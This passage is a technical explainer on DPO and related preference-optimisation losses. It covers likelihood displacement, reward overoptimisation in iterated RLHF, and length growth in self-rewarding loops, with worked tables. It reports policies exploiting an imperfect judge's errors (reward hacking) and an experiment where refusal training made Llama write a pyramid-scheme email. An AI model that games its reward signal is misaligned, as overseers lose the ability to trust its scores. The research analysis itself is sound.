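The fall can be large. In *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), researchers trained the small model GPT-2 Medium on 100 dialogue pairs for 1,000 passes, far more than usual. Between the first pass and the last, the average log-probability fell from −247 to −308 for the chosen answers and from −259 to −437 for the rejected ones. The gap between them grew from 12 nats to 129, even though the chosen answers lost 61 nats.

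### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can answer a question with No, Never or Yes. A judge prefers No to Never, and nobody has rated Yes. The scores of all three answers depend on one shared feature of the model, here called negativity. Reducing it by one unit lowers the score of No by 1 and that of Never by 2, and raises the score of Yes by 1. The model turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one.

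| | Start | Negativity reduced by 1 | Negativity reduced by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 60.0% | 27.9% | 5.2% |
| Never (rejected) | 20.0% | 3.4% | 0.2% |
| Yes (unrated) | 20.0% | 68.7% | 94.6% |
| Odds of No against Never | 3.0 | 8.2 | 22.2 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.598 |

The loss falls at each step because the probability of the rejected answer, "Never", drops faster than that of the chosen answer, "No". Meanwhile, the model becomes more likely to answer "Yes", the opposite of what the judge preferred.

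This depends on the shared feature. If each answer had its own adjustable score, DPO would raise the score of No, lower that of Never by the same amount and leave that of Yes unchanged. Reaching the same loss of 0.598 would then raise the probability of No to 85.6 per cent. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that training on one pair of single-token answers cannot make the chosen one less likely if the model's internal representation of the prompt stays fixed. In a real network, training changes that representation too.

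### Optimal policies that rarely give the chosen answer

Displacement can occur even at the lowest possible DPO loss. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider hard-labelled pairs in which no answer appears twice, and a policy that can set the probability of every answer separately. The loss is then lowest when the gap is infinite, which a policy can reach by giving every rejected answer zero probability and every chosen answer any probability above zero. A chosen answer with a probability of one in a billion then gives the same loss as one with 90 per cent. DPO's optima therefore include policies that put nearly all their probability on text outside the dataset.

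No value of β excludes these policies, because a finite set of pairs determines only a few differences between rewards and does not constrain most possible answers. This is true even though the derivation of DPO starts from a KL penalty for moving away from the reference model.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that applies the penalty only to answers in the dataset. The penalty on one answer is then proportional to t log t, where t is the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. This expression is smallest at t = 1/e, about 0.37, rather than at t = 1. If some unrated answer has at least as high a reward as the rated ones, the best policy under this objective gives every rated answer at most 37 per cent of its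 reference probability, even if the judge chose it.

These results show where training could end, but not whether it would end there. With a single pair and a separate parameter for each answer, gradient descent would raise the chosen answer's probability, as in the second version of the example. Fisch and colleagues therefore also prove a result about a model whose answers share parameters.

### The bag-of-words proof

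A bag-of-words model ignores word order. It has one score θ for each word in its vocabulary and draws every word of an answer independently from the same distribution. If c(y) lists how often each word occurs in an answer y of n words, then:

$$\log \pi(y) = c(y)\cdot\theta - n\log\sum_i e^{\theta_i}$$

Let all scores start at zero, and let D = c(y⁺) − c(y⁻) be the difference in word counts between the chosen and rejected answers, which have the same length. Every DPO update on this pair changes the scores in proportion to D, so after any number of updates θ = τD, where τ only grows. The sum in the formula is at least as large as its largest term, which gives an upper bound:

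$$\log \pi(y^+) \;\le\; \tau\,\big(c(y^+)\cdot D - n\max D\big)$$

The expression in brackets cannot be positive, because the average of D over the chosen answer's words cannot exceed the maximum of D. The bound therefore never rises, and it falls steadily unless every word in the chosen answer has that maximum value. Probability moves to an answer that repeats a word with the largest D.

For example, let the chosen answer be "the cat sat down" and the rejected one "the cat sat up", with a vocabulary of just these five words.

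| | τ = 0 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for the chosen answer | 100% | 5.0% | 0.25% | 0.00003% |
| "the cat sat down" | 0.16% | 0.20% | 0.06% | 0.00003% |
| "down down down down" | 0.16% | 4.0% | 24.3% | 92.3% |

The chosen answer's probability rises slightly before it collapses, which is possible because the proof covers only the upper bound. The probability collapses because three of the answer's four words also occur in the rejected answer. The scores of these three words stay at zero while the score of "down" grows, which lowers their probability.

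Fisch and colleagues conclude that the chosen answer's probability falls fastest when the chosen and rejected answers are similar. Stopping training early enough to protect these pairs may leave the model undertrained on pairs whose answers differ more. Real language models take word order into account, so the proof illustrates a mechanism but does not show that they will repeat a single word.

### Why similar answers fall together

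A short calculation shows when displacement occurs in any network. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities, which are the directions in which to change the weights to make each answer more likely. DPO changes the weights in the direction g⁺ − g⁻. After one small step on one pair, the changes in log-probability are proportional to:

$$\text{chosen: } \|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^-\rangle, \qquad \text{rejected: } \langle g^+, g^-\rangle - \|g^-\|^2$$

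The inner product ⟨g⁺, g⁻⟩ is large when the same weight changes make both answers more likely. The part of the update that lowers the rejected answer's probability then also reduces the chosen answer's. The chosen answer's probability falls overall if this reduction exceeds the increase from its own part of the update, ‖g⁺‖².

Razin and colleagues analyse what this depends on in a language model. The network turns the prompt and the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding. It scores each possible next token by comparing this vector with one stored for that token. To make the mathematics tractable, they treat hidden embeddings as if training could adjust them directly.

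For single-token answers, DPO moves the hidden embedding along the chosen token's unembedding vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens are similar, the subtraction cancels much of what they share, such as a negative meaning. Moving along the remaining direction can raise the probability of an unrelated token, or even one with the opposite meaning.

For longer answers, the similarity of the hidden embeddings also matters. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. If S⁺ and S⁻ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the chosen and rejected answers, the score is:

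$$\text{CHES} = \langle S^+, S^-\rangle - \|S^+\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition for displacement. Its name is slightly misleading because two identical answers score zero. The score is high when S⁻ points in much the same direction as S⁺ but has a larger magnitude, so pairs with a longer rejected answer tend to score high.

The researchers tested the score on two ordinary preference datasets by training three models on groups of 512 pairs, sorted by score. The chosen answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. Two simpler measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement.

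### Displacement from a single prompt

A single preference pair can cause displacement. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned models to say in one word whether they agreed with a statement, then ran 100 steps of DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen word's probability between any two steps, averaged over runs with different prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Chosen word's probability | Words that gained most |
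|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Forms of "no" and "yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Forms of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Forms of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Forms of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The large fall in the third row was harmless because the model still answered yes, but with different capitalisation or a leading space. OLMo did shift towards the opposite answer, but mostly temporarily. After five steps, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average, but by step 25 a lower-case "no" with a leading space had gained 90.

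*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several earlier explanations of displacement, including the initial fine-tuning, limited model capacity and many training samples. In the results above, displacement occurred with one sample in an 8-billion-parameter model, and also in models that had skipped the initial fine-tuning. None of these conditions therefore seems necessary, though they may still make displacement worse.

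### Training to refuse that made models comply

Razin and colleagues' main experiment is more worrying because its only aim was to make models refuse unsafe requests. Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B chat models each wrote two answers per prompt for about 370 unsafe prompts. A judge model identified refusals, which were always preferred to answers that complied. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model chose between them.

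The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70 per cent of prompts. One pass of DPO then reduced Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent and Llama's from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, with similar falls on test prompts. In one example, Llama twice declined to write an email promoting a pyramid scheme, then wrote it after being trained to prefer one refusal to the other.

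The researchers tried three remedies. One added a term to the loss that raises the probability of chosen answers. Another kept only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, adjusted for length. The third used answers from other models, with one refusal and one compliant answer in every pair. All three prevented the fall in refusals, but they affected the chosen answers differently:

| Training | Gemma: change in chosen log-probability | Llama: change in chosen log-probability |
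|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | +20.2 | +28.6 |
| DPO on the filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 |
| DPO on answers from other models | +54.6 | +24.9 |

Filtering raised refusal rates more than the likelihood term did, even though the chosen answers still lost much probability. That probability presumably went to other refusals. A fall in the likelihood of chosen answers is therefore a poor measure of harm without checking which answers replace them.

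The effect may be large partly because the researchers used the highest learning rate that kept training stable. They also ran only one round. A second round might correct some of the damage, because a model that refuses only a third of requests would produce more pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer. Offline training lacks this correction, and a self-rewarding loop would have it only if the damaged model could still score good refusals above harmful answers.

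### Weaker updates as answers converge

Similarity can also make DPO less effective by shrinking its updates. For a pair with margin m, the gradient of the loss is:

$$\nabla L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta m)\big)\,\big(g^+ - g^-\big)$$

The factor 1 − σ(βm) scales the update and shrinks as the margin grows, while the last factor gives the update's direction. If the same weight changes affect both answers almost equally, their gradients nearly cancel.

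Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argue that this happens in self-rewarding loops. They relate the difference between the gradients to the distance between the model's internal representations of the answers, h⁺ and h⁻:

$$\|g^+ - g^-\| \;\le\; C\,\|h^+ - h^-\|$$

If the representations converge and C stays bounded, the update shrinks to zero. The argument is less rigorous than it looks, because C depends on the pair and the proof treats text as continuous. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale gradients by their recent size, so smaller gradients don't necessarily produce smaller weight changes. Instead, noise may make up more of each update.

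Chosen and rejected answers did converge in an ordinary self-rewarding run with Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between their GPT-4o-mini scores shrank ninefold over the rounds, and their internal representations became more similar. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 nevertheless rose from 6.0 per cent before the loop to 11.0, 15.7, 17.1 and 19.7 per cent over four rounds. The shrinking gap is therefore evidence of a weaker training signal, but the policy did not degenerate on AlpacaEval in this run.

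### Pairing new answers with old ones

Wang and colleagues try to keep the two answers apart by drawing them from different stages of training. Each round of Temporal Self-Rewarding works as follows:

1. The current model and the first model each write seven answers to every prompt, and the current model scores all 14.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one, and the lowest-scoring of the 14 becomes the rejected one.
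3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary model.
4. The temporary model writes seven more answers. The best of them replaces the chosen answer if the current model gives it a higher score.
5. DPO then trains the current model on the revised pairs.

Each round of this method needs two DPO runs, so the researchers compared two rounds of it with four ordinary rounds. They also tested a version that used the first model's answers but no temporary model. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B after the last round.

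| Method | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-rewarding | 4 | 19.69 | 19.92 | 8.8 |
| Without the temporary model | 4 | 29.06 | 25.73 | 13.4 |
| Full method | 2 | 29.44 | 27.94 | 14.6 |

Most of the improvement came from the old rejected answers, the simpler half of the method. The comparison matches the number of DPO runs but not all the computation. If the ordinary loop also sampled seven answers per prompt, the full method generated about 50 per cent more answers, although it used half as many prompts.

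The benefit varied widely between models. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 had a win rate of 35.9 per cent with the full method and 18.1 per cent with ordinary self-rewarding, but for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 the difference was less than one percentage point. When an external 13-billion-parameter judge scored the answers, the raw win rate rose from 31.3 to 35.4 per cent in the second round, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6 to 19.9 per cent. Longer answers probably explain much of the rise in the raw rate.

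Repeatedly preferring new answers to old ones can also reinforce whatever distinguishes the two, as continued training did with the traits in Roe and colleagues' runs. The scores in Temporal Self-Rewarding provide some protection against this, but they usually come from the policy itself.

### Whether the two effects conflict

The gradient calculation shows how similar answers can cause both large losses of probability and vanishing updates. If the chosen answer's gradient is g⁺ and the rejected answer's is g⁺ + δ, one small step changes the chosen answer's log-probability in proportion to −⟨g⁺, δ⟩ and widens the gap between the two answers in proportion to ‖δ‖². The table shows the simplest case, in which each gradient is a single number.

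| Chosen gradient | Rejected gradient | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| 1 | 1.1 | −0.10 | −0.11 | +0.01 |
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.10 | +0.09 | +0.01 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As the gradients converge, every change becomes smaller, which supports Wang and colleagues' claim. But the gap's growth shrinks faster than the drop in the chosen answer's log-probability. With a rejected gradient of 2, the chosen answer loses 1 nat for every nat added to the gap, and with a rejected gradient of 1.1, it loses 10. A few updates on nearly identical answers therefore do very little, but training long enough to separate them can displace a lot of probability.

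Similarity alone does not determine whether the answers become more or less likely. When the rejected gradient is 0.9, both become more likely. Displacement occurs when the rejected gradient extends further than the chosen one in the same direction. This is consistent with the finding that pairs with a longer rejected answer often have high CHES scores.

The two studies also measured similarity differently. Wang and colleagues tracked the cosine similarity of final-layer features, which ignores vector length, while CHES depends on it. Wang and colleagues' finding that answers converged therefore does not establish whether the chosen ones lost probability. Displacement and stagnation could both occur in the same loop. Displacement would be more likely while the answers are similar but still distinct, and stagnation once they are almost the same.

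### Supporting the chosen answer directly

The most direct remedy is to reward the policy for keeping the chosen answer likely. Pang and colleagues add the chosen answer's negative log-likelihood, divided by its length in tokens:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\,\log\pi(y^+\mid x)$$

All the experiments used α = 1. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO, especially when the model had already been fine-tuned on them. With the added term, they became more likely, and the gap between chosen and rejected solutions still widened.

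Both parts of the loss mattered. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone reached 65.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 73.1 per cent for the combined loss. It also made the rejected solutions more likely, probably because they shared much of their wording and reasoning with the chosen ones.

The likelihood term starts out weak but does not fade as the margin grows. For a 200-token solution, its direct weight on the chosen log-probability is 0.005. With β = 0.1, DPO's weight starts at 0.05 and falls to 0.005 only when the margin reaches about 29 nats. The likelihood term also rules out the degenerate optima that Fisch and colleagues describe, because the loss grows without bound as a chosen answer's probability approaches zero. However, the term supports every chosen answer equally, including one that won a near-tie by luck.

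Meta used this term in Llama 3 in 2024, with α = 0.2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that it helped to preserve the format of answers and stopped the chosen ones from losing probability. Meta also excluded special formatting tokens, such as the one that marks the end of an answer, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time. Meta suspected that this conflict caused some answers to stop abruptly or repeat themselves at the end.

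*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that a likelihood term in the loss largely kept the probability of chosen answers from falling. It did not test the same training without the term, so its results cannot show how much of a fall the term prevented.

### Setting a finite gap

Other remedies, such as IPO and label smoothing, give the gap a finite target, but they don't determine whether the chosen answer's probability rises or falls. In the three-answer example, IPO's target at β = 0.1 is 5 nats, and reaching it by making No less likely would leave No with a probability of about 0.01 per cent.

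Razin and colleagues also found displacement with IPO. In the refusal experiment, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 73 nats with Gemma and 66 with Llama, somewhat more than with DPO. However, the IPO setting allowed a margin of 50 nats, so the experiment did not test a tight limit. In the single-prompt experiment, the chosen word's probability usually fell less under IPO than under DPO, but the learning rate for IPO was also ten times lower.

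Because IPO gives every pair the same target, more evidence that one answer is better than another can also shrink the gap between them. If B beats A and C beats B, IPO with a target of 5 nats places C 10 nats above A. Adding a third comparison in which C beats A reduces that gap to 6.7 nats. Fisch and colleagues prove this for longer rankings too.

### Learning the gap from a reward model

Fisch and colleagues instead take each pair's target from a separate reward model r. Their method, reward distillation, minimises:

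$$L_{\mathrm{distill}} = \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \beta m\big)^2$$

Here m is the policy's margin in favour of y₁. If the reward model scores y₁ higher by 0.2 and β = 0.1, the best margin is 2 nats, the same as for a soft label of 0.55. A near-tie therefore leads to a small margin, provided that the reward model gives the two answers similar scores.

The researchers prove that this loss recovers the optimal policy for the reward model if the training pairs cover every possible answer. A real dataset covers very few, so both answers in a pair can still lose probability together. A second term restrains this by penalising the KL divergence from the reference model to the policy:

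$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

This penalty reverses the order of the models in the usual one, so it becomes very large when the policy almost never gives an answer that the reference model gives often.

The second term also makes the method more conservative, to allow for errors in the reward model. Fisch and colleagues consider several plausible reward models and seek a policy that improves on the reference even under the least favourable one. They prove that the solution is the best policy for one of these reward models, specifically the one whose best policy is closest to the reference by this reversed KL divergence. In practice, training matches the policy to whichever reward model currently fits it best and adds the KL term.

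To test this, the researchers trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise Reddit posts. They used a separate reward model as the source of true preferences and selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 per cent of comparisons. They trained the ensemble's five reward models on subsets with different length biases.

When longer summaries won at most half of the comparisons, all the distillation methods beat DPO and IPO, and the ensemble generally did best. When longer summaries won more than 60 per cent, distillation from a single reward model did best. On a dialogue dataset without an artificial bias, the advantage was small. The ensemble won 65.8 per cent of comparisons against the SFT model, and DPO won 64.2 per cent.

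This is good evidence that distillation helps with biased preferences, but the experiment used only one offline round. The ensemble's success also depended on knowing which bias to vary. An ensemble made from different checkpoints of one reward model brought no improvement.

### Changing the penalty

Pipano and colleagues address the weakness they identified in DPO's penalty by replacing t log t with (log t)²/2 in their loss, SquaredPO. The new expression is smallest at t = 1, so the penalty no longer favours making every rated answer less likely. SquaredPO resembles DPO with a separate β for each answer, and that β doubles if the answer's probability falls to half its reference value.

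The Llama 3 8B chat model was trained on pairs of Reddit summaries for four passes. Of the chosen summaries that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6 per cent lost more in each of the next three under DPO, compared with 4.2 per cent under SquaredPO. The table shows win rates against the initial model.

| Passes over the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
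| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline but barely improved on the initial model. One possible reason is that its reward for making a chosen answer more likely stops growing once the answer reaches about 2.7 times its reference probability. The chosen summaries still lost some probability on average. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. The experiment also made repeated passes over fixed pairs, which differs from training in rounds with fresh answers.

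Modified losses may not help in general. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison by Li in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed the original after correction for multiple tests. A variant could still prevent a specific failure, such as the loss of refusals, without improving average scores.

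## Reward errors and growing answer length

A better loss cannot make up for a judge that prefers the wrong answers. Overoptimisation occurs when training keeps raising the policy's score from an imperfect judge while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in 2023 by using a large "gold" reward model in place of people and training smaller proxy models to imitate it. They found that optimising hard against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower the gold score, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Meanwhile, the proxy score may keep rising. The gap between the two scores measures overoptimisation, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025).

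### How a policy finds the judge's mistakes

A judge can score almost every answer from the initial model correctly and still push the policy in the wrong direction. Suppose the initial model writes three kinds of answer, and the judge misscores only one kind, which makes up one answer in a thousand. The table shows what happens if each round reaches the best policy for the KL-penalised objective, with β = 0.3 and the latest model as the reference.

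| Kind of answer | Judge's score | True quality | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 89.9% | 61.7% | 20.0% | 2.4% |
| Good | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.0% | 36.4% | 62.5% | 39.3% |
| Flawed | 1 | −1 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 17.5% | 58.3% |
| Average judge's score | | | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Average true quality | | | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.14 | −0.39 |

The first round helps because good answers start out far more common than flawed ones. But each round multiplies the ratio of flawed to plain answers by 28, so the judge's single mistake makes flawed answers dominant by the third round. The average score the judge gives rises throughout. A dataset of 1,000 comparisons between the initial model's answers would contain only about two flawed answers, probably too few to correct the judge.

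*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) analyses the problem as distribution shift. A reward model is trained on the SFT model's answers, but later in training it scores a different policy's answers. If the reward model cannot match human preferences everywhere, the version that fits the SFT model's answers best will generally not be the best one for the later answers. Collecting more comparisons of the SFT model's answers does not remove this error.

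Their remedy gives each old comparison a weight:

$$w = \frac{\pi_t(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_t(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_1(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_1(y^-\mid x)}$$

Here π₁ is the SFT model and π_t is the current policy. Comparisons get more weight when the current policy is likely to write the answers being compared. Training alternates between refitting the reward model with these weights and updating the policy, and needs no new labels. The method beat standard reinforcement learning and DPO on summarisation and chat.

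The weights can become extreme for long answers. If every token in two 200-token answers became 5 per cent more likely, the weight for that pair would be about 300 million. Raising the weights to a power between 0 and 1 makes them less extreme but introduces some bias. Reweighting also cannot train the reward model on a kind of answer that is missing from the old data.

### Four rounds with a retrained judge

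Iterated RLHF tackles the shift by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers and retraining the reward model on them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested whether this cures overoptimisation or merely delays it. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges. Each of the four rounds worked as follows:

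1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picks the better one.
2. A new proxy reward model trains on the comparisons, always starting from the same initial model.
3. The policy trains against the proxy for 6,000 steps of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a very weak KL penalty.

The study therefore provides more evidence about judges and starting points than about the DPO loss. The researchers ran most configurations with eight random seeds. They scored the policies on 2,000 unseen instructions and compared the scores at equal KL divergence from the SFT model.

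Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds. In the configuration that kept all comparisons and restarted the policy from the SFT model, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from the SFT model, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at such distances. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four in every configuration.

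Average scores did not show all of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which can reveal disagreement about the highest-scoring answers. The distributions first converged and then diverged as the policy moved further from the SFT model. This happened in every round, but fastest in the first.

#### Which comparisons to keep

Training the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far worked best, especially at distances of 50 to 200 nats. Training it on only the newest comparisons, or on a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds, worked less well but was still much better than stopping after one round.

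However, by the fourth round the full dataset contained 4,000 comparisons, while the sample from all rounds and the newest data contained 1,000 each. The sample did only slightly better than the newest data, so the number of comparisons probably mattered more than their age. A run with 4,000 comparisons from the latest policy would have tested this directly.

Another option is to keep the old reward models instead of the old data. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of combining all the reward models trained so far: averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, and averaging their weights. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging the scores was not significantly better than using the newest model alone. With the 160-million-parameter models, by the fourth round, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score both came close to the results of keeping all the data. Both methods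 have to run every reward model on every answer, whereas averaging the weights leaves only one model to run.

#### Where the policy starts

Each round can start training from the SFT model, the latest policy, or a mixture of the previous round's starting and final weights.

| Starting point | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| SFT model | Least overoptimisation, with improvement each round |
| Interpolated weights | Improved on average, but strongly overoptimised runs did not recover |
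| Latest policy | Overoptimised again in round 2, and the average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds 3 and 4 |

The same sampling of comparisons worked well with restarts, but the runs that continued from the latest policy failed. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to falling entropy after prolonged optimisation, which would leave even a better judge with few different answers to compare. Restarts also limited the build-up of traits in Roe and colleagues' experiment. But a restart discards useful changes as well as harmful ones, which may limit how much the policy can gain. Interpolation worked considerably better with the larger reward model.

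#### What the small models and simulated judge leave uncertain

The models are very small by current standards. Wolf and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues' findings that policy size did not change the shape of the overoptimisation curve and that larger reward models overoptimise less. The general pattern may therefore hold for larger models, but there is little reason to expect their gains to flatten after exactly three rounds.

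The simulated judge is a bigger concern because the gold model is itself an imperfect reward model. If it overrates long answers, the proxy will learn to do the same. Both scores would rise together, and the error would look like an improvement. The gold model is also more consistent than a group of human judges would be.

Each round also ran for a fixed 6,000 steps, long enough for the first-round policy to pass its best point, so the next round could start from a damaged model. Stopping at the best checkpoint might make continued training much safer, and the researchers stress early stopping.

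Running more rounds is also not guaranteed to make the loop converge. The loop would be stable if retraining the reward model on the new policy's answers did not change it. The convergence theorem that Wolf and colleagues consider holds only if small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers, which PPO generally does not ensure.

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that retraining the judge can even reinforce its errors. The policy's answers become the judge's training data, so each policy update also affects the next judge, but standard training ignores this effect. The researchers derive the reward that would take it into account. If the judge learns true quality U by minimising squared error, their formula becomes:

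$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + k(x,y)\,\big(U(x,y)-r(x,y)\big)$$

Here k measures how much training the judge on this answer would shift the average score of the policy's answers. When k is positive, the added term lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises the reward of underrated ones. Without it, the policy can move towards answers the judge overrates, and retraining may then fail to correct the judge. In small experiments, this failure was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

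Their method adds an approximation of the missing term to policy training. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, it produced better answers than the standard loop. Wolf and colleagues' results suggest that such a collapse is not inevitable, since even their smallest judges became more reliable with fresh labels. But the best-performing configurations also restarted the policy, which may have prevented the feedback from building up.

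### Length as a visible reward error

Most reward errors are hard to detect without a better judge, but length is easy to measure. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) give a well-known example of answers growing longer. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on about 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to judge answers. In each DPO round, the model then wrote four answers per prompt and scored each one three times on a five-point scale. The answers with the highest and lowest average scores formed the preference pair.

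| | After fine-tuning | DPO round 1 | DPO round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Average answer length | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| Pairwise agreement with human rankings | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The paper gives no unit for length, but AlpacaEval lengths are normally in characters. Answers more than doubled in length while the win rate doubled. This win rate is not adjusted for length, so some of the gain may come from the evaluator's preference for longer answers. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and found a growing advantage over the SFT baseline. The added text was therefore probably not just padding, though people can also favour long answers.

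The model's agreement with human rankings rose at the same time, which suggests that it was becoming a better judge of the human-written answers used in that test. The test does not show how well the model judged its own increasingly long answers. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have affected the results and that they had not established whether reward hacking, the exploitation of a judge's errors, could occur.

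*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that DPO's implicit reward had little or no length bias on the original preference data. On answers from the trained policy, however, length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in reward. A developer who tested the reward only on the original data would have missed the bias.

Iteration can compound a reward's bias towards long answers, because training on long winning answers makes the next round's answers longer. In the first round of self-labelling in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, chosen answers were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. Subtracting a length penalty from the implicit reward made them on average 21 characters shorter than rejected ones.

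Longer answers can still be better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) measured how much DPO improved three Tülu 2 models on ordinary AlpacaEval and on a version that controls for length. Controlling for length reduced the gain from 4.7 to 3.2 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 8.3 to 7.0 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. Most of the improvement remained, at least after a single round of DPO.

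### Similar answers as another explanation

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) suggest in *AIPO* that the DPO loss may partly cause length growth. Their method, agreement-aware iterative preference optimisation, is unrelated to Identity Preference Optimisation despite the similar name.

Their evidence starts with one pass of DPO on 60,000 pairs. They kept the same prompts and judge, a small ranking model called PairRM, but changed who wrote the answers. The policy's answers averaged 1,623 characters after training on existing answers from other models and 2,198 after training on its own.

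The policy's own answers were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.86 between the chosen and rejected answers, compared with 0.64 for the existing pairs. Shen and colleagues argue that such similar answers are hard for a judge to rank, but the loss still forces the policy to separate them. They hypothesise that this produces excessively large updates and makes answers longer and less informative.

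This explanation is incomplete, because similar answers tend to shrink DPO's updates and random labelling mistakes would not consistently favour long answers. A steady increase in length seems to need a further cause, such as a judge that slightly favours longer answers. That bias could matter more when the answers are similar, because they differ less in quality.

AIPO changes the loss according to how strongly the reference model already agrees with the judge. If m is the usual DPO margin, the new loss is:

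$$L = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(m-\alpha s_{\mathrm{ref}})\big) - \frac{\lambda}{|y^+|}\log\pi(y^+\mid x), \qquad s_{\mathrm{ref}}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

The last term of the loss is the same kind of likelihood term that Pang and colleagues used. The new part is αs_ref, which strengthens the update when the reference model assigns a higher likelihood to the chosen answer than to the rejected one, and weakens it when the rejected answer has the higher likelihood.

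Suppose the reference model gives a short answer a log-probability of −80 and a longer one −120. With α = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the initial update has a weight of 0.55 if the judge chose the short answer and 0.45 if it chose the long one. Ordinary DPO would use 0.5 in both cases.

AIPO therefore works partly as a length penalty, since long answers usually have lower total probability. Shen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.69 between an answer's length and its log-probability, and −0.47 between s_ref and the difference in length. The weaker second correlation suggests that AIPO is not only a length penalty. But its success does not show that similarity caused answers to grow longer, because much the same correction would be needed if a biased judge had caused the growth.

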